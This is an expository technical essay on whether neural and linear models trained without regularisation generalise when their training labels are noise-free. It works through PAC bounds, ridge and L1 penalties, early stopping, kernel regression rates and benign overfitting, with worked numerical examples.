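# Do neural networks trained without regularisation generalise when their training labels are exact?

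## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, a training procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. The purpose is to predict the labels of inputs outside that set. Practitioners often add an explicit regulariser, a deliberate constraint on how the network fits the examples. A common reason is that real labels contain errors, and a network that matches every label also matches the wrong ones.

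Some training sets have no wrong labels, for example when a program labels pairs of numbers with their sums. It is unclear whether a network trained on such a set would predict just as well without regularisers.

Training error is the average error on the training examples, and test error is the average error on fresh examples from the same source. A network interpolates the data if it fits every training label perfectly. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of the theory, pairs interpolation with overparameterisation, which means having more adjustable weights than a perfect fit requires. An overparameterised network usually has a continuum of perfect fits. Some of them predict well on new inputs and others badly, although all have zero training error.

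Four regularisers matter most here. An L2 penalty, or weight decay, adds to the training error a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls all the weights towards zero. *Regularization*, a chapter of course notes from McGill University, explains that an L1 penalty uses the sum of their absolute values instead and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Dropout, which Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described in *Dropout* (2014), switches off randomly chosen units during training so that units cannot adapt too closely to one another. Early stopping halts gradient descent before it converges, typically when the error on held-out examples starts to rise.

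### The case for leaving regularisers out

Any of these restraints can make the network fit its training labels less closely than it could. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe the classical rule as trading fit for simplicity. This helps when the network would otherwise have fitted noise. When every label is right, fitting the labels more closely also means fitting the truth more closely, at least at the training points, so giving up fit seems to bring no benefit.

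*A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) studies a linear network, the student, that learns from labels produced by another linear network, the teacher. If the labels contain random errors, the best strength for the weight decay is the variance of those errors divided by the mean squared size of the teacher's weights, so the best strength is zero when the labels are exact.

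But Krogh and Hertz also proved that weight decay selects the smallest of all the weight settings that solve the learning problem, whether or not the labels are noisy. So the case for leaving it out is incomplete, and how much that matters depends on what else might select among those settings.

### What exact labels guarantee

Classical learning theory does have a guarantee for perfect fits to exact labels. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class H of candidate functions, one of which is correct everywhere, and suppose the n examples are independent draws from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every member of H that fits all n examples has a test error of at most

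(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / n,

with natural logarithms. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a paper on learning programs from examples, credits the theorem to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984.

The proof starts with a function whose test error exceeds ε. Such a function agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such functions, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. The proof uses no penalty and no rule for choosing among the functions that fit the sample, because the bound holds for all of them at once.

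For example, 100-bit programs can compute at most 2¹⁰⁰ functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 69.3. With δ = 0.01, the other term adds 4.6. After 1,000 exact examples, every such program that fits them all therefore has an error of at most 7.4%, and after 10,000 examples, at most 0.74%. Exact labels help a good deal here. The representative general-purpose bound that Belkin gives, which allows for noisy labels, shrinks only as 1/√n, so ten times the data reduces it by a factor of about three.

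The bound becomes uninformative when H is large. If H can fit every two-class labelling of the n training inputs, it contains at least 2ⁿ functions. Then log |H| is at least 0.69n, and the bound on the test error is at least 69%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin. Practical networks have far larger classes. An image network with 1,649,402 weights, stored at 32 bits each, can be in about 2 to the power of 53 million states. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives an upper bound of roughly 730 on the error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

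A network may still generalise when a bound is too loose to guarantee that it will. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that a bound may be valid and still numerically loose for interpolating models. There is no longer a guarantee that every perfect fit will generalise, and there cannot be one, because a class this rich can include a function that gives the right label on each training input and answers "no" everywhere else.

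*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* also gives a weaker version of the guarantee for a class sorted in advance into finite groups, for instance by program length. The error bound for a fit from group number ℓ depends on the size of that group, and it increases modestly to account for the sorting, because log(π²ℓ²/6δ) replaces log(1/δ). A 100-bit program that fits 1,000 exact examples now has an error of at most 8.4%, even if longer programs in the class could fit anything. The guarantee now depends on which fit the training procedure returns.

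### Three sources of test error

A perfect fit to the training data can still predict badly on new inputs for three reasons, and exact labels remove only the first. First, the fit may contain fitted noise, which is error learned from wrong labels. Second, the sample may contain too little information for any method to tell which of several plausible targets produced it. Third, the training procedure may select a perfect fit that predicts worse than the sample and a sensible assumption would have allowed.

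Suppose the teacher in Krogh and Hertz's linear network has 100 weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and the student trains on 60 exact examples. With suitably scaled inputs, the test error equals the average squared difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. The 60 inputs span 60 of the 100 directions in weight space, and gradient descent recovers the teacher exactly along those directions. The examples give no information about the other 40, so gradient descent leaves the student where it started along them.

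A student that starts at zero therefore misses the teacher's component in 40 directions, for an average error of 0.4. No method could do better on average, so this error comes from too little information. A student that starts from random weights as large as the teacher's also keeps its own random component in those directions, which doubles its average error to 0.8. The extra 0.4 comes from a poor choice of starting weights, since starting at zero fits the same data with less error. Random mistakes in the labels would add further error because the student would fit them too.

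Even very weak weight decay would eventually remove the extra 0.4, because no training example constrains the student's leftover component. The penalty would thus halve the test error even though the labels are exact. Starting from zero achieves the same reduction without a penalty. Whether an unregularised network does well on exact labels can therefore depend on its initial weights, which have nothing to do with the labels.

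### What counts as an exact label

A label is exact if it equals a fixed function of the network's input. Examples are the sum of two whole numbers and, up to rounding, the output of a deterministic simulator when the network's input includes everything that affects that output. If the simulator also uses a random seed that is not part of the network's input, its labels count as noisy here, even though each one correctly records the simulator's output.

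Labels that people assign to photographs are less exact. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 pictures in ten classes, has images of only 32 by 32 pixels. A labeller may make a mistake, and an image that small may not show clearly whether an animal is a cat or a dog. The label noise in such collections can still be small (Belkin treats one ten-class benchmark as essentially deterministic), so they are useful evidence about nearly exact labels but weaker evidence about exact ones.

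Correct labels can also behave like noisy ones. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂x₃, the inputs are independent with mean zero, and the student can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The product x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with each input, so it acts as random scatter around x₁ for this student. A student with enough weights to pass through every training point will adjust them to fit the scatter, and its predictions elsewhere will suffer as they would from random label errors. Krogh and Hertz proposed such random errors as a simple model of learning a function that the network cannot represent. Whether a penalty has any scatter to suppress therefore depends on the student as well as on the labels.

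### Random labels and the present puzzle

Krogh and Hertz argued that one should not expect good predictions from a non-linear network with more weights than examples, and remarked that this agreed with the folklore of the time. Large image networks later routinely predicted well despite having more weights than examples. The modern debate about why began with an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016).

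"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" reports experiments that replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random class and left the training settings of standard networks unchanged. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on test images, where guessing scores 10%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted the training set perfectly when random pixels replaced the images. When only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomised, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with that fraction towards 90%, the error rate of guessing.

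Zhang and colleagues supported this by constructing a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labelling of n inputs, each made up of d numbers. For 50,000 colour images the size of CIFAR-10's, that is 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network had.

On the true labels, the same architecture predicted most test images correctly, even without its regularisers. Limited capacity cannot explain this, because the network had the capacity to memorise. Weight decay did not reliably limit that capacity either: with it switched on, the Inception network still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, although AlexNet, an older image network, failed to converge on them. The same researchers' 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, describes regularisation as a way of breaking ties when infinitely many solutions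 agree with the data, a description that does not mention noise.

Exact labels remove part of the puzzle. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, regard noise as the key to the mystery, and point out that theorists have studied perfect fits to noise-free data for decades. Noise matters because, if coin flips replace a fraction q of two-class labels in both the training and test sets, no predictor can get its test error below q/2. An interpolating network has zero training error, so the gap between the two errors is at least q/2 however much data there is, and a bound cannot work by showing that the gap is small. This obstacle disappears when q = 0. Belkin accordingly interprets the random-label experiment as leaving room for data-dependent bounds, as long as the best achievable error is close to zero.

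There is still a choice among perfect fits, and Sterkenburg and colleagues place the puzzle there in their August 2026 paper. The classical explanation of good prediction was that the learner had a simple class of functions or gave up some fit for simplicity. Overparameterised networks do neither. The explanation now favoured is that the class is complex but training picks a simple function from it, where "simple" may mean small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation is missing a step. They know of no theorem that ties test error to the simplicity of a single function, and that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. The classical theorems tie test error to the size of a class, and they hold just as well for a small class of very complicated functions.

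The objection seems right about what can be proved. The grouped bound above favours short programs only because somebody put them early in the list, and a list that opened with convoluted programs would favour those instead. Such bounds do give non-trivial figures for some real networks, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they are tight only when the fitted network compresses well under the chosen ordering, which is again an assumption about the data. They consider several ways to justify such an assumption, from claiming that the world is simple to studying one domain at a time, and endorse none. They cite work by Damien Teney and colleagues that found the built-in preference of a common type of network to be close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. If that is correct, exact labels alone do not determine whether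 an unregularised network generalises, and the same network may do well on one noise-free function and badly on another.

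## When the best penalty is zero in linear and kernel regression

Linear regression is the easiest setting in which to check whether a penalty helps when the labels are exact. A linear model with more features than examples can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, and its average test error has a known formula. The formula is also relevant to some neural networks. If a network is wide enough, training may change its weights so little that the output is almost a linear function of those changes, and training then amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) describe this link in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. They also describe its limit, which is that most networks learn their features during training, while a linear model's features stay fixed.

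### The error of the smallest perfect fit

Suppose that an input consists of d independent features, each with mean zero and variance 1, and that the label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance s². Exact labels have s² = 0. Let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, which measures the strength of the signal. The student trains on n examples, and g = d/n is greater than 1. Test error here means the average squared gap between the prediction and the noise-free label on fresh inputs, so a student that always predicts zero has a test error of r². (Robust risk, which allows a small worst-case shift of each input, is a different measure.)

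The minimum-norm interpolator is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent converges to it without any penalty if all the weights start at zero. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the only perfect fit that is such a combination. Ridge regression converges to the same fit as its penalty shrinks to zero, so "zero penalty" below means the minimum-norm interpolator.

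When d and n are both large, its test error is

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1).

The r² term comes from the part of the signal that the student misses. Like the earlier student with 100 weights and 60 examples, this one recovers the true weights only along the n directions that the training inputs span. The inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so on average their span contains a fraction n/d = 1/g of the squared length of the true weights, and the student misses the remaining 1 − 1/g.

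The term with s² is the error from fitting noise. To match the noisy labels, the student adds the smallest weights that reproduce the n noise values. If X is the table of training inputs and e is the list of noise values, these extra weights have squared length eᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e. For Gaussian features this averages s²n/(d − n − 1), which approaches s²/(g − 1). When d is only slightly larger than n, some combinations of training inputs nearly cancel out, and fitting the noise along them takes very large weights. Small weights are enough when d is much larger than n.

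Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, proved that eᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e is also the lowest error that any perfect fit to these noisy labels can have, even one chosen by someone who knows the true weights. With exact labels this minimum is zero, because the true weights fit them perfectly.

The table uses r² = 1, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Its last two columns come from Hastie and colleagues' formulas for ridge regression.

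| d/n | Exact labels, no penalty | Noise variance 0.2, no penalty | Best ridge penalty for the noisy labels | Error with that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.091 | 2.091 | 0.22 | 0.396 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.922 | 2.00 | 0.918 |

Noise raises the error most when d is close to n. At d/n = 1.1 it raises the error from 0.091 to 2.091, and a well-chosen penalty removes most of the increase. At d/n = 10 the noise adds only 0.022, and the best penalty removes 0.004 of that.

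The formula does not require Gaussian features. Hastie and colleagues proved it for any independent features without very heavy tails. They also proved it for features computed by a layer of neurons with fixed random weights, as long as the activation function has no constant or linear part and the true weights are random.

### The best ridge penalty

Ridge regression minimises the mean squared training error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without this penalty, if the training inputs have variance v along a direction in weight space, the student's estimate of the true component along that direction has an error of variance s²/(nv). Ridge regression multiplies the estimate by v/(v + λ), which is less than 1.

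Shrinking an unreliable estimate can make it more accurate on average. If the true component has mean square A and the error has variance B, the best multiplier is A/(A + B). Here A is r²/d, because the signal is spread evenly over d directions, and B is s²/(nv). The best multiplier is therefore v/(v + s²g/r²), which is what ridge regression applies when

λ = s²g/r².

The best penalty does not depend on the variance v, so it is the same in every direction. The formula is Krogh and Hertz's rule, noise variance over mean squared weight, with an extra division by n because the training error here is an average rather than a sum. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, obtained the same formula for correlated features, assuming that the true weights are independent random draws of equal average size. In practice s² and r² are unknown, but Hastie and colleagues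 showed that, with noisy labels, choosing the penalty by predicting each training example from the others gives the same error as the best penalty in the limit of large samples.

When the labels are exact, the best penalty is zero. The student's estimates are already correct in the directions covered by the training data, so shrinking them can only make them worse. In the other directions, its weights are still zero if they started at zero, so a penalty would not change them. This second point does not apply to the earlier student, which started with large random weights.

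The student can predict poorly even when the best penalty is zero. With ten times as many features as examples, its test error on exact labels is 0.9, which is barely better than always predicting zero. The student fits every training example exactly, and no ridge penalty would reduce its test error. The examples contain too little information, so any improvement has to come from knowing more about the true weights.

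### Sparse weights and the L1 norm

We might know that most of the true weights are zero, but the minimum-norm interpolator makes poor use of this. Muthukumar and colleagues describe its failure as signal "bleeding" from the right features into many others.

An example with waves can be worked out by hand. Let the features be the complex waves e^(2πikx) for k = 0, 1, …, d − 1, and let the training inputs be n evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Two waves whose frequencies differ by n have the same value at every training point, so if d = 10n, each wave has nine duplicates on the training set. Suppose that the true function is a single wave with weight 1. The minimum-norm interpolator gives a weight of 0.1 to that wave and to each of its nine duplicates, because these weights have a squared length of 0.1, while the true solution has a squared length of 1. The ten waves differ between the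 training points, so the student makes errors there. The missing 0.9 of the true wave adds 0.81 to the mean squared error, and each of the nine false waves adds 0.01. The total is 0.9, as in the table.

Choosing the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, can avoid this. Take one training example with features 2 and 1 and label 2, and let the true weights be (1, 0). The perfect fits are the pairs (w₁, w₂) with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The one with the smallest sum of squares is (0.8, 0.4), which gives some weight to the irrelevant feature. The one with the smallest L1 norm is (1, 0), with a norm of 1 compared with 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4), so the L1 rule recovers the true weights exactly.

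The L1 rule does not always recover the true weights. If they are (0, 1), the label is 1 and the rule gives (0.5, 0).

Suppose a change to the true weights leaves every training label the same. The change adds its full size to the L1 norm wherever the true weight is zero, and elsewhere it reduces the norm by at most its own size. So the true weights have the smallest L1 norm if every such change puts more than half of its total size on weights that are truly zero. In the example, the possible changes are multiples of (1, −2), which put two-thirds of their size on the second weight, so the condition holds when the second weight is the one that is zero but not when the first is.

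Random inputs make the condition easier to meet. If only five of 1,000 features matter, a typical change that preserves the labels is spread over all 1,000 weights, so only about 0.5% of its size falls on those five. The condition must also hold for the least favourable change, so the number of examples must be comfortably larger than the number of features that matter, though it can be far smaller than the total number of features. Evenly spaced points are a bad case for the wave example because sharing the weight among the ten duplicates leaves the L1 norm at 1, so the rule does not single one out. Irregularly placed points remove the exact duplicates.

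The L1 and L2 solutions both fit every label but assume different things about the function, and here there is no noise for the L1 norm to control. An L1 penalty produces the L1 solution as its strength goes to zero, whereas a fixed positive strength would pull the weights away from their correct values. So with exact labels the strength should be as close to zero as possible, but the kind of penalty can determine whether the test error is 0.9 or 0. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that a student can recover a signal from fewer examples than features only if the signal is sparse. One weakness of the L1 rule is that it concentrates the noise in a few features when labels are noisy.

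### Why early stopping resembles a ridge penalty

Early stopping often replaces a penalty, and in linear regression the two are nearly interchangeable. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares them by treating gradient descent, started from zero weights, as a continuous process. The training time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

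Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance v, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−tv) of the distance to the perfect fit by time t. Ridge regression with λ = 1/t covers a fraction tv/(1 + tv). The two fractions are close when tv is small and both approach 1 when it is large:

| tv | Gradient descent stopped at time t | Ridge with penalty 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
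| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |

In both methods, the student fits the high-variance directions almost fully and barely fits those with variance far below 1/t. Training longer has much the same effect as lowering the penalty.

Ali and colleagues proved that the two methods also have similar errors. At every time t, the average squared distance between the student's weights and the true weights is at most 1.69 times what it would be with a ridge penalty of 1/t. The factor is 1.69 because the fraction for gradient descent is never more than 1.2985 times the fraction for ridge, and 1.2985 squared is about 1.69. The result needs no assumption about the features. If both methods use their best settings and the true weights are random with no preferred direction, early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the error of ridge regression. In a simulation with 500 examples, 1,000 features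 and as much noise as signal, this ratio was only 1.004.

With exact labels, the only error is the remaining distance between the student's weights and the true weights. Gradient descent leaves a fraction e^(−tv) of the initial distance, and ridge regression leaves 1/(1 + tv), which is never smaller. Gradient descent stopped at time t is therefore at least as close to the true weights as ridge regression with penalty 1/t, and it gets closer the longer it runs. For independent, equally scaled features, this distance is also the test error, so stopping early saves computing time but does not improve predictions.

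### When exact labels and a zero penalty come apart

These results assume that the student can represent the true function and that the signal is spread evenly over the features. If either assumption fails, the best penalty may no longer follow the noise in the labels.

Hastie and colleagues considered a model that uses only some of the features that determine the label. If all the features are independent, the omitted ones act as additional noise. Suppose the included features carry 80% of the signal, there are twice as many of them as examples, and the labels have no added noise. Their formulas then give a test error of 0.80 without a penalty and 0.71 with the best penalty, which is 0.5.

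These labels are not exact, since the student's input does not determine them. But a student trained on exact labels can be in much the same position if it cannot represent part of the target, such as the product x₂x₃ in the earlier example.

Conversely, zero can be the best penalty for noisy labels. In another of Hastie and colleagues' models, a few hidden variables determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of those variables. The best ridge penalty was zero when there were 20 examples per hidden variable, many more features than examples, and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

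The noise in the features explains this. Ridge regression adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix XXᵀ, which records how similar the training inputs are to one another. Independent noise in a large number of features adds roughly a constant to the same diagonal, because each input's noise is similar only to itself. The noise therefore already acts as a ridge penalty, and adding another would regularise too much.

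### How quickly the error falls in kernel regression

Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed set of features that a similarity function, the kernel, defines implicitly. There may be infinitely many features, and their variances, which are the kernel's eigenvalues, differ widely. A student with little or no penalty learns the features with large eigenvalues first and needs more examples to learn the others.

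Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, worked out how the test error falls as n grows when the eigenvalues follow a power law, with the k-th largest equal to k^(−a). They call a the capacity. A second number, the source r, measures how much of the target function lies in the features with large eigenvalues. (It has nothing to do with the signal strength r².) A larger r makes the target easier to learn. With exact labels and no penalty, the error falls as

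n^(−2a·min(r, 1)).

With noisy labels and the best penalty for each sample size, it eventually falls only as

n^(−2a·min(r, 1)/(1 + 2a·min(r, 1))).

For a = 2 and r = 0.5 the exponents are 2 and 2/3, so ten times as much data divides the error by 100 if the labels are exact and by about 4.6 if they are noisy. Some papers had reported much faster rates than the classical theory allowed, and one earlier group had attributed this to the difference between typical and worst cases. Cui and colleagues traced it to label noise, since the classical results were for noisy data with a tuned penalty and the newer papers had used data without noise.

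A small amount of noise makes no visible difference when there are few examples. Suppose the noise in the same example has a standard deviation of 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the error falls as n^(−2) until it reaches about the noise variance, 0.0001, at roughly 100 examples. After that, a student without a penalty stops improving, while one with a tuned penalty improves more slowly, settling into the n^(−2/3) rate by about 10,000 examples. If the standard deviation were ten times smaller, these changes would occur at about 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples.

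Cui and colleagues explain why label noise makes a penalty worthwhile only once the sample is large enough. In small samples, the student learns the important features well and fits the noise using features with small eigenvalues, which have little effect on its predictions. With more data, further progress depends on learning those minor features too, and the noise fitted there interferes, so a penalty helps. Nearly exact labels can therefore behave like exact ones at every sample size someone has available, but stop doing so when the dataset grows.

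Cui and colleagues do not fully justify one step of their mathematical derivation, but their simulations match the result closely. They also tested it on images of digits and clothes and on the critical temperatures of superconductors, adding the label noise themselves. When they trained without a penalty to tell T-shirts from coats, a single curve showed both the fast decline and the later plateau. The differences between the rates were much smaller than in the worked example. For those clothing images, a was about 1.3 and r about 0.13, which gives exponents of about 0.34 with exact labels and 0.25 with noisy ones. Ten times as much data would therefore divide the error by about 2.2 with exact labels and 1.8 with noisy ones.

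When labels are exact, any penalty that shrinks faster than n^(−a) gives the same rate as no penalty, so we cannot tell from these rates whether zero is the best penalty. To choose between zero and a small positive penalty, we need to know the constant in front of the rate.

### A condition on the target function

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, calculated that constant. They describe a task by two exponents, α and β. The kernel's i-th largest eigenvalue is i^(−α), and the target's squared coefficient on the i-th feature, with features scaled to variance 1, is i^(−β). When β is large, the features with large eigenvalues account for most of the target. In Cui and colleagues' notation, α is a and β is 1 + 2ar.

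Their measure of how closely the student fits its data is the fitting ratio, training error divided by test error. It is zero for a perfect fit and approaches 1 as the penalty grows. For exact labels and large samples, their theorem gives a simple answer:

- If β is at least α, the best fitting ratio is zero, so the student should have no penalty.
- If β is less than α, the best fitting ratio is (α − β)²/((α − 1)²β²), so the student should have a positive penalty even though its labels contain no noise.

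For α = 2 and β = 1.5, the optimal fitting ratio is 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11, which means the student performs best when its training error is about a ninth of its test error.

The reason a penalty can help without any noise is visible in the formula for the test error. The student learns a fraction Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the target's component on feature i, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue and κ is a threshold that falls with more data and rises with a larger penalty. With no penalty the fractions add up to n. The expected squared error on a fresh label, noise included, is approximately

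n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × (unlearned part of the target + noise variance),

where the unlearned part is the sum of (1 − Lᵢ)² times the squared coefficients. The unlearned part of the target appears next to the noise and has the same effect. For a student with too few examples to learn the fine detail of a function, that detail is as good as random. The factor in front, which is greater than 1, is the price of fitting it anyway. A penalty reduces this factor but increases the unlearned part.

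The formula also reproduces the earlier linear result. With ten times as many equally scaled features as examples, every Lᵢ is 0.1. The unlearned part is 0.81 and the factor is 1/0.9, so the error is again 0.9.

For power-law tasks with exact labels, the trade-off reduces to one line. If ρ is the square root of the fitting ratio, the test error for large n is proportional to

(1 − ρ)^(−(β − 1)) / (1 + (α − 1)ρ).

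As ρ rises from zero, the numerator grows at the rate β − 1 and the denominator at the rate α − 1, so a small penalty helps exactly when α is greater than β. For α = 2 and β = 1.5, the error is lowest at ρ = 1/3, and a perfect fit's error is about 9% higher. For α = 2 and β = 3, which correspond to the example with a = 2 and r = 0.5, a perfect fit is best, and a penalty that brings ρ to 1/3 raises the error by 69%.

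A feature with eigenvalue λᵢ and true weight w contributes λᵢw² to the target. If all the weights have the same average size, the squared coefficients are proportional to the eigenvalues, which gives the boundary case β = α. Dobriban and Wager assumed this case, and their formula also gives a best penalty of zero for exact labels. When β is greater than α, the weights are smaller on the minor features, so the target is easier than ridge regression allows for. A negative penalty would then be better still, and zero is best only among non-negative penalties. When β is less than α, the weights are larger on the minor features, and too much of the target lies in features the student cannot yet learn.

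The same theorem shows how much noise a student without a penalty can tolerate. Divide the noise variance by the test error that the student would have with exact labels and no penalty. Zero remains the best penalty as long as the result is at most

(β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

For α = 2 and β = 3 the limit is 0.5, so a perfect fit to noisy labels is better than any penalised fit when the noise variance is up to half the error that exact labels would leave. Benign overfitting is a weaker property, since it requires only that a perfect fit does little harm. The error left by exact labels falls as n grows, so a fixed amount of noise eventually exceeds the limit, which is the crossover described by Cui and colleagues.

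Simon and colleagues proved these statements about the error formula, which depends on the assumption that the features behave like independent Gaussian variables. The theorem applies to kernels with infinitely many features, which they found perform best when the penalty is tuned.

### Kernel tests on images

Simon and colleagues tested the theorem on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They used a kernel derived from an infinitely wide convolutional network, which is designed for images, and trained it to sort the images into ten classes. They varied the ridge penalty and recorded the test error and the fitting ratio.

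With the original labels, the best fitting ratio was close to zero on all three collections, and larger penalties made the predictions worse. Adding random noise to the labels moved the best fitting ratio above zero, as the theorem predicts. A further test on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, gave consistent results.

The theory also predicted the shape of the curves. Simon and colleagues estimated α from how the kernel matrix changed as they added examples, and β from how quickly the test error fell without a penalty. From these two numbers they predicted how the test error would depend on the fitting ratio, apart from its overall scale. They set the scale to match the measured error at a fitting ratio of zero, so agreement there was guaranteed, but the predictions were also accurate at other ratios. The test error without a penalty kept falling as a power of n, with no sign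 of levelling off, which suggests that the original labels contain very little noise.

This is good evidence that nearly exact labels can make a perfect fit the best choice on real data. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because a kernel's features stay fixed during training. The result also depends on the kernel, since α and β describe the kernel and the data together.

Cui and colleagues' measurements suggest that the choice of kernel could affect whether the best penalty is zero. They estimated the exponents for separating even from odd MNIST digits with two kernels. For a polynomial kernel, their figures convert to α = 1.2 and β = 1.36, which satisfy the condition for a zero penalty. For a Gaussian kernel, they convert to α = 1.65 and β = 1.32, which do not. In the Gaussian case, Simon and colleagues' formula would put the optimal fitting ratio at about 0.15, and a perfect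 fit would have about 7% more error than the best penalised one.

Those figures are rough. Cui and colleagues estimated the exponents directly from the kernel matrix and the labels. When Simon and colleagues tried a direct method on artificial data with α = 1.1 and β = 1.3, it returned 0.90 and 1.37. An error of that size could reverse the result for the polynomial kernel, though probably not for the Gaussian one. If the estimates are roughly right, the best penalty for the same images with the same exact labels is zero with one kernel and small but positive with the other.

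## What a perfect fit costs when some labels are wrong

Most research on interpolation concerns noisy labels, which are harder than exact ones because a perfect fit also reproduces their errors. Proofs that a student predicts well despite noise therefore tend to apply to exact labels too, but proofs that it predicts badly often don't, because the noise is what causes the bad predictions.

### How noise can hide in weak directions

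Overfitting is benign if a student fits noisy labels perfectly and its predictions still approach the best possible ones as the amount of data grows. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed when this happens for the minimum-norm interpolator in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. The noise must be spread across many directions of weight space that hardly affect predictions on new inputs.

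Suppose each input has 10 strong features with variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones with variance 0.001, and the student trains on 1,000 examples. Together, the weak features add about 100 to each training input's squared length. The inner product of two different inputs over these features is only about 0.3 in size, because the 100,000 products mostly cancel.

The student can fit a label error of size e by adding e/100 times that input's weak features to its weights. This changes the prediction by e at the training input but by only about 0.003e at a fresh one. Over all 1,000 training examples, the squared changes at a fresh input add up to about 1% of the noise variance. The student also estimates the strong features' 10 weights from 1,000 noisy labels, which adds nearly another 1%.

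Bartlett and colleagues' general conditions use two measures of effective rank. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the features, and define

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

If the features after the first k all have the same variance, both measures equal the number of those features. They are smaller if the variances are unequal. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Up to constant factors, noise of variance s² then adds an error of s²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}). Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows:

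- r₀/n, so that the weak features do not drown out the signal;
- k*/n, so that there are few strong features compared with examples;
- n/R_{k*}, so that there are many more weak features than examples.

In the example these ratios are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.01.

With infinitely many features and fixed variances, few spectra meet the conditions. One that does is λ_k = 1/(k ln²(k + 1)), but k*/n and n/R_{k*} both shrink very slowly, roughly like 1/ln n, which is still 0.07 at a million examples. The spectrum λ_k = 1/k² fails because k*/n never shrinks. Its variances after the k-th add up to about 1/k, so r_k is about k and k* is about bn.

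Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of features is finite but grows faster than n. Even if the main variances fall exponentially, adding a small equal variance to every feature is enough, as long as the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. These results apply to the L2 norm. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), whether the L1 rule overfits benignly can depend heavily on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

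### What remains when the labels are exact

The signal part of Bartlett and colleagues' bound depends on r₀/n but not on the other two ratios, and it is the only part that remains when labels are exact. In the example, the weak features act as a built-in ridge penalty, so the student learns about 91% of each strong weight. The loss is the square of the 9% shortfall, or about 0.8% of the strong features' contribution. The spectrum 1/k² fails with noisy labels but not with exact ones, because its r₀ is only about 1.6.

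The signal part of the error can still be large, even without label noise. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analysed a stylised linear model in which one direction with variance 100 determines the label and 50,000 irrelevant directions have variance 1, so r₀ is 501. With 500 examples, the minimum-norm interpolator has a test error of 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best predictor that combines the training inputs linearly reaches 0.25 with about 15 examples, but to do so it must predict about 26 on training points whose label is 1.

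The interpolator predicts poorly because its weight on the useful direction is too small. A ridge penalty would shrink that weight further and make the predictions worse. Ranade and Sahai came close to the best predictor with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent at a large learning rate. So a perfect fit to exact labels can be far from the best choice even when a ridge penalty would not improve it.

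Theorems about noisy labels do not always extend to exact labels as the noise rate goes to zero. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, proved separate results for clean labels and for labels flipped with probability η. The total feature variance required by the noisy-label result contains a factor of 1/η, which grows without limit as η approaches zero, while the clean-label result has no such factor. These conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so the factor may come from the method of proof.

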